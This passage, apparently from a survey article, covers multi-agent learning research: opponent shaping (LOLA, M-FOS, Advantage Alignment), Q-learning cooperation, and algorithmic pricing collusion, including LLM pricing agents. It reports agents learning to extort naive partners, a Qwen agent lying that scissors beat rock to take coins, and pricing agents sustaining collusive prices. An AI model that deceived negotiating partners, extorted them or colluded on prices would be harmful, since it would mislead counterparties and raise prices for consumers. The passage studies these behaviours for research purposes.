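The term δ ∇₁V₁ is the ordinary policy gradient. The rest is the shaping term, which is a product of two factors. ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in agent 1's policy would alter the direction in which the partner learns, and ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 would gain or lose from a change in the partner's policy. The full derivative has another term because ∇₂V₁ also depends on θ₁, but Foerster and colleagues omit it to focus on the partner's learning.

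In the simplified model, agent 1 gains 2 − (p − q) for each unit increase in x. Raising p strengthens the partner's incentive to cooperate at a rate of 2, and raising q weakens it at the same rate. A LOLA agent therefore changes its two probabilities in proportion to

- for p: −x + 2η[2 − (p − q)]
- for q: −(1 − x) − 2η[2 − (p − q)].

The expression for q is always negative, so agent 1 learns to defect after a defection. The expression for p is positive if η is large enough. If p, q and x all start at 1/2, for example, p rises when η is above 1/8. Once p exceeds q by more than 1/2, a naive partner starts to learn cooperation. If η is at least 1/2, agent 1 ends at p = 1 and q = 0, which is tit-for-tat. Only the shaping term pushes p up, since the ordinary gradient pushes both probabilities down.

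In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81.0%, against 20.8% for naive pairs, and averaged −1.06 per round. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, the figures for LOLA were 66.4% and −1.17. In mixed pairs, LOLA agents did better than their naive partners. The row agent's payoff comes first:

| | Naive | LOLA |
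|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| LOLA | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

An agent earns more with LOLA whichever learning rule its partner uses. The choice of learning rule is a game between the agents' owners, and in this case self-interest leads both owners to choose LOLA, which produces cooperation.

LOLA requires access to the partner's policy, which may not be available if someone else owns the partner. Foerster and colleagues also tested agents that estimated the partner's policy from its behaviour. They used the Coin Game, in which two agents, each assigned a colour, collect coins on a small grid. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it picks up, but its partner loses 2 points if the coin is the partner's colour. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour, compared with about 60% when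 they had to estimate each other's policies.

### How shaping turns into extortion

The shaping term leads agent 1 to reward its partner only because doing so benefits agent 1, so a shaper may not cooperate fully. In the simplified model with η at about 0.42, p settles at 0.8 instead of 1. The partner still does best by always cooperating, but agent 1 defects in a fifth of the rounds. Agent 1 averages −0.8 per round and the partner −1.4, while two tit-for-tat players would get −1 each.

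With q = 0, agent 1's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of −2 is x(2 − p), and the partner's gain is x(2p − 1). At p = 0.8 these are 1.2x and 0.6x, so agent 1 gains twice as much as its partner no matter how often the partner cooperates. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can enforce such a relationship alone, remembering only the previous round. Game theorists call these policies extortion strategies. A partner that only adjusts its policy to raise its own payoff will give in, because refusing to cooperate would leave it with −2. It can resist only by accepting −2 for long enough to make the extorter change its policy, and a naive learner cannot plan to do that.

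*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) showed that a learning agent can discover extortion without being programmed to use it. The paper's method, M-FOS, treats the whole training process as a larger game in which each step is one complete episode of the prisoner's dilemma. M-FOS takes both agents' current policies as input, chooses its own policy for the next episode, and receives that episode's payoff as its reward. The partner then updates its policy as usual. M-FOS maximises its total payoff over 100 such steps, while LOLA looks only one update ahead. M-FOS can therefore accept a loss now to shift the partner towards a policy that earns M-FOS more later.

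Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the naive learner −2.14. An agent that always defects never averages less than −2, so the naive learner would have done better by defecting throughout. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the naive learner became cooperative. It then alternated between extortion and outright defection, exploiting the several updates a gradient learner needs to react.

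Lu and colleagues also tested M-FOS against a partner that saw M-FOS's next policy in advance and played the best response to it. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, and the two agents' payoffs had the nearly linear relationship typical of extortion.

M-FOS doesn't need access to its partner's internal workings. In the Coin Game, it observed only the partner's behaviour and scored 44.26, while a partner trained with PPO scored −24.62.

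### When two shapers meet

LOLA assumes its partner is naive, which is false when the partner is another LOLA agent. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in turn. The shaping term can also remain nonzero at a stable outcome of the original game and push the agents away from it.

The error does little harm in the prisoner's dilemma, where Lu and colleagues found that two LOLA agents averaged −1.09, but it does much more harm in chicken. In their version of chicken, two drivers get 0 each if both swerve and −100 each if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. LOLA agents learned to go straight to force the other driver to swerve. This earned 0.94 against a naive learner, but two LOLA agents kept crashing and averaged −85.96 each.

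Foerster and colleagues tested whether a more sophisticated agent could exploit LOLA. They gave one agent an update that correctly assumed its partner was using LOLA, and both agents did slightly worse than two ordinary LOLA agents. M-FOS did exploit LOLA, averaging −0.73 in the prisoner's dilemma while LOLA averaged −2.09. Lu and colleagues got this result when they trained M-FOS with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and mutates the best policies. When they trained it with PPO, it only matched LOLA's score.

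Two M-FOS agents also face an equilibrium selection problem, because the larger game they play has several equilibria too. Lu and colleagues took inspiration from Harsanyi and Selten's tracing procedure, which selects an equilibrium by starting all players from a shared expectation about how the others will behave. Each M-FOS agent trains only against naive learners at first, then gradually more against the other M-FOS agent, until the two train only against each other. Pairs trained this way averaged −1.01 in the prisoner's dilemma, mostly by playing something close to tit-for-tat, and −0.01 in chicken. M-FOS agents therefore cooperate with each other even though they extort naive learners, at least when both have followed this schedule.

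### Which part of the update selects the equilibrium

Shaping changes the outcome, but an agent that looks ahead also anticipates its own future learning. In May 2026, Shcherbinin and colleagues separated these two influences using Meta-MAPG, a method Kim and colleagues published in 2021. Meta-MAPG looks several updates ahead for all agents and adds two terms to the ordinary policy gradient. The own-learning term accounts for the effect of an agent's current policy on its own later updates, and the peer-learning term accounts for its effect on the other agents' later updates.

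At an equilibrium, an agent's own policy gradient and own-learning term are zero, but the peer-learning term may not be, since a change in one agent's policy may still change what the others learn. Shcherbinin and colleagues prove that if the correction points towards a chosen equilibrium from nearby policies, adding it enlarges the region from which they can guarantee convergence. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the correction points that way, and in another game or near another equilibrium it might not.

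They then ran each combination of terms with 100 seeds and counted the runs that ended in cooperation:

| Update | Stag hunt | Iterated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning term only | 27% | 8% |
| With peer-learning term only | 42% | 32% |
| With both terms | 42% | 37% |

The own-learning term made no difference by itself. The gap between 32% and 37% is well within the statistical uncertainty, so the peer-learning term may account for the whole effect in both games. Most runs still ended without cooperation.

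Meta-MAPG enlarged the stag hunt's cooperative basin from 27.0% to 42.6% of starting points, mostly by adding points close to the boundary between the two basins. From 72 of the 441 points tested, Meta-MAPG usually reached cooperation and policy gradient usually failed to. The reverse was not true of any point. Strengthening the correction raised the share further, to 62.8% at the highest strength tested. Larger steps alone did not explain the result. When Shcherbinin and colleagues scaled up the ordinary policy gradient so that its early updates were as large as Meta-MAPG's, it still reached cooperation from only 27.2% of starting points.

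Because the peer-learning term doesn't vanish at an equilibrium, leaving it on makes the agents settle slightly away from the equilibrium of the original game. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore propose a schedule called shape-then-cool, which applies the term early in training and later removes it. If the agents have entered the right region by then, ordinary policy gradient brings them to the equilibrium. In a stag hunt test with 80 seeds, 42.5% of runs with this schedule ended in cooperation, compared with 41.25% when the term stayed on and 31.25% without it. Removing the term didn't undo its effect, but the test also showed no practical harm from leaving it on.

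The evidence from neural networks is much weaker. Shcherbinin and colleagues trained neural-network agents on five tasks, with 25 seeds per method. In a cooking task that requires two agents to work together, the version with only the peer-learning term had the highest average score, 4.77 against 3.10 for ordinary training. But a single run that scored 117 contributed 4.68 of that average, and the median was zero for every method. With the schedule that removes the correction, none of the 25 runs succeeded. In a neural-network version of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, every run of every method ended in mutual defection. The other three tasks showed no clear differences. Peer-learning has therefore been shown to select equilibria only in small games, where a few numbers can describe each policy.

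### Patience and exploration in Q-learning

Agents can also learn to cooperate without shaping. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculated when ordinary Q-learners can sustain cooperation. Their agents remember the previous round and explore by choosing a random action with probability ε. A policy counts as stable if its chosen action is strictly the best one after every possible outcome of the previous round, when the partner uses the same policy.

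Suppose that cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 3. Mutual cooperation then pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 0, a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets −1. Two cooperative policies can be stable in this game:

- Grim trigger cooperates only after mutual cooperation. An agent that defects gets 3 once and nothing afterwards, while an agent that keeps cooperating gets 2/(1 − γ) in total. Cooperation is better if γ > 1/3.
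- Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates when both agents made the same choice in the previous round and defects otherwise. An agent that defects once gets 3, then 0 as both defect, and then 2 per round again. Cooperating throughout gives 2 and 2 in the first two rounds, which is better if γ > 1/2.

In general, for benefit b and cost c, the thresholds are c/b for grim trigger and c/(b − c) for win-stay, lose-shift. They apply when exploration is very rare. The formulas for positive ε give the following ranges for this example:

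| Policy | Stable with very rare exploration | Stable with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | any γ | any γ |
| Grim trigger | γ > 0.33 | 0.39 < γ < 0.97 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | γ > 0.50 | γ > 0.65 |
| Tit-for-tat | never | never |
| Always cooperate | never | never |

Grim trigger fails when γ is too high, because very patient agents do better by not punishing. After a breakdown, an agent that cooperates has a small chance of choosing the same round in which its partner cooperates by accident, which would restore mutual cooperation. If γ is high enough, that chance outweighs the payoff lost by cooperating while the partner defects. Win-stay, lose-shift recovers by itself, since two agents that have both defected cooperate in the next round. But it fails for every γ once ε exceeds about 0.23, because random choices interrupt cooperation too often.

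Tit-for-tat fails this test even though two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium condition considers only payoffs from the start of the game, where both players cooperate and neither ever has to retaliate. Exploration causes accidental defections, after which a patient agent does better by forgiving a tit-for-tat partner than by retaliating. Whether a strategy passes also depends on the payoffs. In the game that Foerster and colleagues used, the benefit is 2 and the cost is 1, so win-stay, lose-shift would need γ > 1, which is impossible.

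Permanent defection remains stable however patient the agents are, so agents may not learn to cooperate even when the thresholds show that cooperation can last. Geng and colleagues simulated agents that started at permanent defection, with a benefit of 5, a cost of 1 and γ at 0.999. The agents usually moved to win-stay, lose-shift because random variation in the experience they learned from pushed them out of the defecting basin. In a stag hunt, agents that updated on smaller batches of experience had noisier estimates and escaped sooner.

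Exploration can also make agents appear to cooperate in a one-round game. If both agents start with sufficiently high estimates for their actions and ε is below 1 − √(c/b), or about 0.42 in the example, they can settle into cooperating most of the time. Defection has a higher payoff, but they try it too rarely to correct their estimate of it. More exploration removes this outcome and leaves only defection.

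The opposite can happen when cooperation affects the environment. In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied actor-critic agents in a prisoner's dilemma with a prosperous state that defection can degrade. A moderate reward for randomness weakened the agents' preference for defection, which helped preserve the prosperous state and made cooperation more valuable. At an intermediate level of exploration, patient agents could reach the cooperative equilibrium from any starting point.

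### Language models in social dilemmas

A language model starts multi-agent training with a policy learned from human text rather than a random one, and further training has usually made it cooperative. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether this protects models from learning to defect. They used two games about dividing items and the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with its actions renamed A and B so that models would be less likely to recognise it.

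In one of the division games, Trust-and-Split, each player holds a private rock-paper-scissors hand. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other values each at 1. The players exchange messages and then claim coins. If their claims total more than ten, they split the coins in proportion to their claims. Each player averages 50 per round if the player with the winning hand always takes all the coins, but 27.5 if both always claim all of them.

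Piche and colleagues first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with standard reinforcement learning in self-play, where each agent maximised only its own reward. All of them became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, their payoffs started above the mutual-defection level and gradually fell to it. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins. The models therefore did not start deep enough in a cooperative basin of attraction for cooperation to survive training.

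LOLA is impractical for language models because its computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche and colleagues instead adapted Advantage Alignment, a cheaper shaping method that Duque and colleagues had introduced. An action's advantage is the amount by which its expected payoff exceeds the average for that situation. Standard training makes agent 1's action at time t more likely in proportion to its advantage for agent 1, written A₁(t). Advantage Alignment uses this weight instead:

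A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k), summed over all earlier times k < t.

A₂(t) is the partner's advantage, and β sets the strength of the shaping. The sum is positive if things have recently gone well for agent 1 and negative if they have gone badly. Suppose an action has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and 2 for its partner, and βγ equals 1. If the sum is 1, the weight is −1 + 2 = 1, so agent 1 becomes more likely to help. If the sum is −1, the weight is −1 − 2 = −3, so agent 1 becomes less likely to help. Agents trained with this rule therefore learn to return good treatment and punish bad treatment.

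Using Advantage Alignment, Piche and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with eight seeds per game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with each other and with a partner that always cooperated. Against one that always defected, they lost only the first round. In Trust-and-Split, Piche and colleagues compared them with greedy agents from standard training and with cooperative agents trained to maximise both players' total reward:

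| First agent | Second agent | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on the total reward got the best result when paired with each other, but had no defence against greedy agents. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned a somewhat lower shared payoff but were better protected against greedy agents. They also exploited partners that never punished them, as a self-interested shaper would.

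A harder test is whether a new agent can learn to exploit a fixed one. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen agent against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model run with low reasoning effort. The Qwen agent learned to exploit it in Trust-and-Split, sometimes by falsely claiming that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. By contrast, new agents trained against fixed Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate, because they could not earn more any other way. However, these new agents used standard reinforcement learning. Piche and colleagues did not train a long-horizon shaper such as M-FOS against their agents, and they offer no worst-case guarantee.

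The training was also unreliable. Two of the eight seeds still ended in greedy play, as did every run without the shaping term. In the other division game, agents also played greedily when they were not trained against a pool of earlier versions, although the pool alone did not produce cooperation. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down and the model's outputs became malformed.

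Advantage Alignment also requires the partner's advantages during training, though not afterwards. A developer who trains both agents can easily provide them, but separate owners would have to share their agents' rewards and might have reasons to misreport them.

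## Pricing algorithms: competitive or collusive prices

Two firms that sell similar products face a version of the iterated prisoner's dilemma. They earn more if both keep their prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the other. When learning algorithms set the prices, training can end at competitive prices or at much higher ones. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so it may not cover algorithms that learn to set high prices without communicating.

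### Why both price levels can be stable

Much of the research uses a simulated market from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two firms set their prices at the same time in every round, and each unit costs 1 to make. At prices p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

and earns (p₁ − 1)q₁. A firm sells more when its own price falls or its rival's price rises. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy neither product.

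In a single round, the equilibrium is for both firms to charge about 1.47, the competitive price. If they acted as one monopolist, they would charge about 1.92. Profits at these two prices form a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Charge 1.92 | Charge 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge 1.92 | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.12, 0.37 |
| Charge 1.47 | 0.37, 0.12 | 0.22, 0.22 |

Charging the competitive price in every round is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, but patient firms can sustain the monopoly price too. Suppose both firms charge 1.92 until one deviates, and then both charge 1.47 forever. A firm that makes the best undercut, to about 1.66, earns 0.41 in that round and 0.22 in every later round. A firm that stays at 1.92 earns 0.34 in every round, which is better if the discount factor γ is above about 0.39. Many prices between 1.47 and 1.92 can be stable in the same way.

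### High prices from Q-learning

Calvano and colleagues gave each firm a Q-learning agent that remembered both prices from the previous round. An agent could choose from 15 prices, so there were 225 possible memories and 3,375 pairs of a memory and a new price. The agent kept an estimate Q for each pair. After charging price p with memory s and seeing the new memory s′, it changed one estimate:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [profit + γ max Q(s′, p′)],

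where the maximum is over all prices p′ it could charge next. In the main experiment α was 0.15 and γ was 0.95. The agents chose at random with a probability that started at 1 and shrank to 67% after 100,000 rounds and 2% after a million. A run ended once neither agent's policy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain, which is 0 if the firms earn the competitive profit and 1 if they earn the monopoly profit. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, with 1,000 runs each, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In the main experiment it was 85%. Several changes to the market or the agents lowered it:

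| Setting | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Main experiment | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | below 60% |
| Less patient agents (γ = 0.35) | 16% |

The figure for less patient agents is close to competitive, because just rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available one would produce a gain of about 12%. Agents without memory also priced almost competitively. Both results fit the theory, since punishment requires memory and deters only agents that care about the future.

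Calvano and colleagues looked for punishments directly by forcing one trained agent to cut its price for a single round and then letting both agents follow their learned policies. The other agent cut its price in response, and prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. For example, when both agents had been charging 1.78, the other agent dropped its price to about 1.54. The forced cut lowered the first agent's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

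Only about 28% of runs ended with both firms charging the same constant price, while the others ended with unequal prices or a repeating cycle. The average profit gain also varied with the agents' starting estimates. It was lowest when they began with estimates based on a competitive or permanently punishing rival, though it stayed above 70%.

### What the algorithm learns from

*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) compares pricing agents that update their estimate only for the price they charged with agents that also calculate what they would have earned at every other price.

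In the simplest market, the agents cannot punish each other because they have no memory and ignore future profits. The two firms sell identical products that cost 2 per unit to make. Customers buy one unit in total from the cheaper firm, at any price up to 10. If the prices are equal, each firm sells half a unit. The competitive prices are 2.03 and 2.13.

Suppose both firms charge 8 and earn 3 each. Undercutting slightly would earn almost 6, but an agent that learns only from the price it charged may never discover this. Its profit estimates start between 10 and 20, above any possible profit, so at first every price it tries earns less than estimated and it switches to another. If it tried 7.9 while its rival was cheaper, it earned nothing, and its estimate for 7.9 may have fallen below 3. Once both agents' estimates for all other prices are below 3, they stay at 8 permanently. If both agents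 instead evaluate every price, they immediately find that undercutting is more profitable, and prices fall towards cost.

In 100 runs, agents that learned only from the price they charged settled at a median price of 8.34 and never below 5.06. With the second method, every run settled at 2.13 after about 105 rounds. Asker and colleagues prove that, when agents ignore future profits, the second method can settle only at prices that are an equilibrium of the one-round game. The first method can settle at any available price if the starting estimates are varied enough.

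More exploration helped only partly. The agents tried random prices during the first 10,000 rounds, and even when they did so often enough to try every price at least 48 times, the median was still 4.15. Giving the agents a little economic knowledge worked better. An agent that sells half a unit at 8 can infer that it would have sold at least as much at 7 and at most as much at 9. Its profit would therefore have been at least 2.5 at 7 and at most 3.5 at 9, and it can correct estimates outside those limits. With these corrections, all runs settled between 2.03 and 3.84.

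Memory and foresight raised prices further. The median prices with two firms were:

| Agents | Learning from the charged price | Learning from every price |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, future ignored | 8.34 | 2.13 |
| Memory, future ignored | 8.75 | competitive |
| Memory, γ = 0.95 | 10.00 | 6.25 |

Most of the increase in the middle column therefore occurs before punishment could have any effect. The last row shows that learning from every price doesn't guarantee competition once agents care about the future. Agents can calculate what an undercut would earn today, but they never observe how the rival would respond. Their estimates of that response depend on the random starting values and on any exploration, and those estimates can deter undercutting much as a real threat would.

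### Punishment or incomplete learning

High prices could thus arise because the agents deter undercutting, or because they haven't learned that undercutting is profitable. In the first case, the outcome can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. In the second, the learning rule has stopped at prices that a better-informed firm would undercut. Better learning would tend to remove high prices in the second case but could leave them in place in the first.

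Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested the punishment explanation on 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents in the same market. After training, they switched learning off and forced one agent to cut its price. As in the earlier result, the rival's price fell, in 1,013 pairs, and both firms' prices usually recovered. They then forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. The rival cut its price in 960 pairs, from 1.78 to about 1.51, although nobody had undercut it. This result alone doesn't rule out punishment, because a punishment rule could react to any departure from the agreed price.

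The recovery of prices is also weaker evidence than it looks. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, the agents' policies led back to the same prices or price cycle from every possible starting combination, so their prices would have recovered after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues also observed this in 92% of their runs, but took it to mean that cooperation could survive accidents during exploration.

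After a forced one-round price cut, the agent returns to its learned policy, but a firm trying to exploit its rival could choose all its later prices too. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable way to do this against each trained agent and found that it raised profit by 17.5% on average. In 1,023 pairs, at least one agent could earn more by changing its policy, so those pairs were not at an equilibrium.

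This seems to conflict with the original study, which found equilibrium play in about half the runs of its main experiment and an average loss of only 0.2% from imperfect responses. That check covered the prices the agents normally charged, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe the losses it measured as one-step losses. A one-step check can miss a deviation that is profitable only over several rounds. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also trained their agents somewhat differently, for a fixed two million rounds with a restart every 10,000.

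The high prices also depended heavily on agents facing the partners they had trained with. On an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, pairs that had trained together averaged 0.669. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents from separate runs, the index fell to 0.134. In a similar test in the original study, the agents kept learning after they were re-paired. Their profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, but they recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. An agent's pricing policy is therefore largely a convention it shares with its training partner.

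Two results support the punishment explanation. After small forced price cuts in the original experiment, both agents cut their prices further in the next round, which would not happen if they were simply drifting back to the usual price. Impatient agents and memoryless agents also set near-competitive prices, which suggests that Calvano's agents, which explored extensively, weren't merely stuck like those of Asker and colleagues. When Calvano and colleagues replaced random exploration with very high starting estimates, closer to the design Asker and colleagues used, the agents colluded almost perfectly. The group later classed high prices of this kind as spurious and those in its main experiment as genuine collusion.

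Agents trained with other algorithms have also learned high prices. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes neural-network agents whose high prices follow a recognisable pattern of reward and punishment. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) trained actor-critic agents that could choose any price on a continuous scale. They could reach high prices within 50,000 rounds, and in 36% of simulations learned punishments made one-round deviations unprofitable. In the others, the available gain from deviating was typically only hundredths of a percent. These tests covered only one-round deviations, so longer ones might still be profitable, as they were against the Q-learning agents.

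High prices are well established in these simulations, but the evidence that punishments sustain them is weaker, at least for simple Q-learning. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms can sustain high prices without punishment, so a regulator that tests only for punishments could miss them. It is also unclear how much of this applies to real sellers. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widely used in commercial pricing.

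Asker and colleagues cite evidence from a real market, a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by up to 38% after stations appeared to adopt pricing algorithms. *Learning to Charge More* cites the finding that such software raised margins only in markets with more than one station. This suggests that the increase came from weaker competition. If the software had only been better at judging demand, stations without rivals would have benefited too.

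### A learning rule that provably selects high profits

Simulations show where particular algorithms end up, but they don't identify the rule by which one stable outcome wins over another. In October 2026, Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, proved such a result for a different kind of learner. Each agent holds a belief about the other players' policies and revises it in four steps:

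1. Play. The agent plays close to the best response to its belief. It keeps this policy fixed for an epoch, a long block of rounds, and records what it observes.
2. Test. At the end of the epoch, the agent may run a statistical test of whether its observations fit its belief. It does so with a fixed probability, independently of the other agents.
3. Resample. If the test rejects the belief, the agent draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the agent usually keeps it, but with probability ξ^f(V) it explores by drawing a new one anyway.
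4. Update. The agent switches to a near-best response to its current belief, and the next epoch begins.

V is the total discounted payoff that the agent expects under its belief, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1. The trainer chooses the transformation f, which is positive and increasing, so an agent that expects a higher payoff explores less. For example, if f(V) = V and ξ = 0.1, an agent that expects a payoff of 2 explores after 1% of the tests its belief passes, and one that expects 3 explores after 0.1%.

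By the main theorem, the outcomes that dominate in the long run as ξ approaches zero, called stochastically stable, are ones where each agent's belief is close to the others' actual policies, so the policies form an approximate equilibrium. Among all outcomes with this property, the stochastically stable ones maximize the lowest transformed value f(V) of any player.

The proof depends on how the agents leave an outcome. While every player's belief fits, the agents stay where they are until one of them explores, and the player with the lowest transformed value is the most likely to do so. The new belief it draws can change its policy so much that every player's belief becomes wrong, including its own. All the players then reject their beliefs and can reach any other equilibrium without further exploration. The agents therefore leave an outcome about as rarely as its least satisfied player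 explores, wherever they go next, and they spend nearly all their time at the outcome that is hardest to leave.

Suppose that a game has two such equilibria, one with values of 5 for player 1 and 2 for player 2, and the other with 3 for each. Using f(V) = V for both players selects (3, 3). Halving player 1's transformed value selects (5, 2):

| Transformation | Transformed values at (5, 2) | Transformed values at (3, 3) | Selected |
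|---|---|---|---|
| V for both players | 5 and 2, lowest 2 | 3 and 3, lowest 3 | (3, 3) |
| V/2 for player 1, V for player 2 | 2.5 and 2, lowest 2 | 1.5 and 3, lowest 1.5 | (5, 2) |

Halving player 1's value makes that player explore more readily at every payoff. At (3, 3), its exploration probability rises from ξ³ to ξ^1.5, so it disrupts that equilibrium more often. At (5, 2), player 2 is still the more likely to explore, and its exploration probability is unchanged. The process therefore selects (5, 2), as it does when player 1's value is multiplied by any positive factor below 2/3. If both players' values are halved, the process selects (3, 3) again. A rule that favours the highest total payoff, such as Pradelski and Young's, would favour (5, 2) without any adjustment, because its total is 7, compared with 6 at (3, 3).

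Longer memory cannot lower the selected minimum. An agent that remembers four rounds can ignore the oldest and behave as if it remembered three, so every outcome available with the shorter memory remains available. The longer memory may also add better outcomes.

Wang and Wu apply this to Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities instead of prices and the market price falls as total output rises. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. In the one-round equilibrium, each of two firms produces 4 and earns 16. If each produced 3, each would earn 18. A firm could then earn 20.25 by deviating to 4.5, its most profitable quantity. It would gain 2.25 once, but lose 2 in each later round that both firms punish the deviation by producing 4. Two rounds of punishment are enough to deter it if the discount factor γ is above about 0.67, and firms that remember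 two rounds can carry them out.

Permanent competition is still an equilibrium here, but the worst-off firm earns only 16 per round. The selection rule excludes it because another equilibrium gives each firm nearly 18. This is the idea behind the collusion theorem, under which every firm earns more in every stochastically stable outcome than the worst-off firm earns in the competitive equilibrium. If the firms are identical, profits can come arbitrarily close to the highest level possible when they produce equal quantities, which in this example is the monopoly profit.

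The theorem requires that some combination of quantities pay every firm more than the competitive equilibrium does. The firms must also be patient, remember enough rounds and observe one another's output with little error. They must all use this learning rule with the same transformation, and the trainer must choose the other learning parameters suitably. Wang and Wu call collusion inevitable under these conditions, but they do not show that Q-learning or a commercial pricing system behaves this way.

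The theorem also doesn't cover how long selection takes. In the example with a common transformation, (3, 3) lasts roughly 10 times as long as (5, 2) when ξ is 0.1 and 100 times as long when it is 0.01. But the same reduction in ξ increases the wait for player 2 to explore and disrupt (5, 2) from about 100 tests to about 10,000. Each epoch must be long enough for the tests to be reliable, and the agents then need to draw beliefs that fit one another. The number of possible histories also grows quickly with memory. Two firms with 15 options each have 225 possible histories if they remember one round and more than 11 million if they remember three.

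Real firms might also be unable to follow the procedure. Agents need to know how actions determine their payoffs to calculate best responses, and they must all start and end their epochs together. In the repeated games, they also need to restart play from an empty history many times. Wang and Wu leave it to future research to develop a decentralised version that works at larger scale.

### Language models that set prices

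A firm can also give a language model written instructions and a record of past prices, and ask it to choose the next price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues that tests whether such agents reach high prices without being told to collude. These agents don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds of trial and error to price sensibly, so slow learning is less of an obstacle for them than for Q-learning agents.

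Language models can carry lessons between rounds as text. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), an experiment with four models from four providers, one pricing agent's prompt included the note that "small moves are not followed". An agent can use a note like this to predict how its rivals will respond, whereas a Q-learning agent would have to build up that prediction from many separate estimates.

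*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested how easily high prices break down. Two patient agents running on the same model kept prices 22% above the competitive level with DeepSeek-R1 and 57% above it with a closed-source model. Differences between the agents weakened this effect, but a difference in size alone did not meaningfully deter collusion between two patient models, one with 14 billion parameters and the other with 32 billion.

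A written instruction not to collude had a much larger effect. Two patient agents lowered their price to 1.04, which was 29% below the competitive level and close to the cost of production. Agents that ignored the future lowered theirs to 1.05, but agents with little data about the market charged 1.44, only 2% below the competitive level. A firm charging 1.04 could earn more in a single round by raising its own price, so an owner who wants to maximise profit would have little reason to add the instruction voluntarily.

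## Owners with opposed interests: tilting the outcome through one's own agent

High prices suit every firm in a market. In other games, each stable outcome favours a different owner, so each owner has a reason to influence the learning in its own favour. The game of chicken introduced earlier is a simple case:

| | Yield | Drive on |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Drive on | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

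Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other one yields. If the partner yields with probability y, the expected payoff is 6y + 2(1 − y) for yielding and 7y for driving on, so driving on is better only if y is above 2/3.

### Commitment through training

Suppose both owners' agents learn by the simple policy gradient from the stag hunt, and yield with probabilities p and q. Then p changes at the rate 2 − 3q and q at the rate 2 − 3p. The difference p − q grows at the rate 3(p − q), so the agent that starts out slightly more willing to yield ends up always yielding. With random starting points, each owner gets 7 half the time and 2 half the time, an average of 4.5.

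An owner can do better with an agent that always drives on and never learns. An adaptive partner gets 2 by yielding and 0 by driving on, so it learns to yield, and the owner of the unyielding agent gets 7. Game theorists call this commitment. A player gains by giving up the freedom to change its action, because the other player then has to adjust. The owner doesn't need to announce the commitment, since the partner learns from experience. This works only if the partner is still learning. Against a fixed policy, an unyielding agent can earn no more than an adaptive one eventually would.

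The owners' choice of agent is itself a game of chicken:

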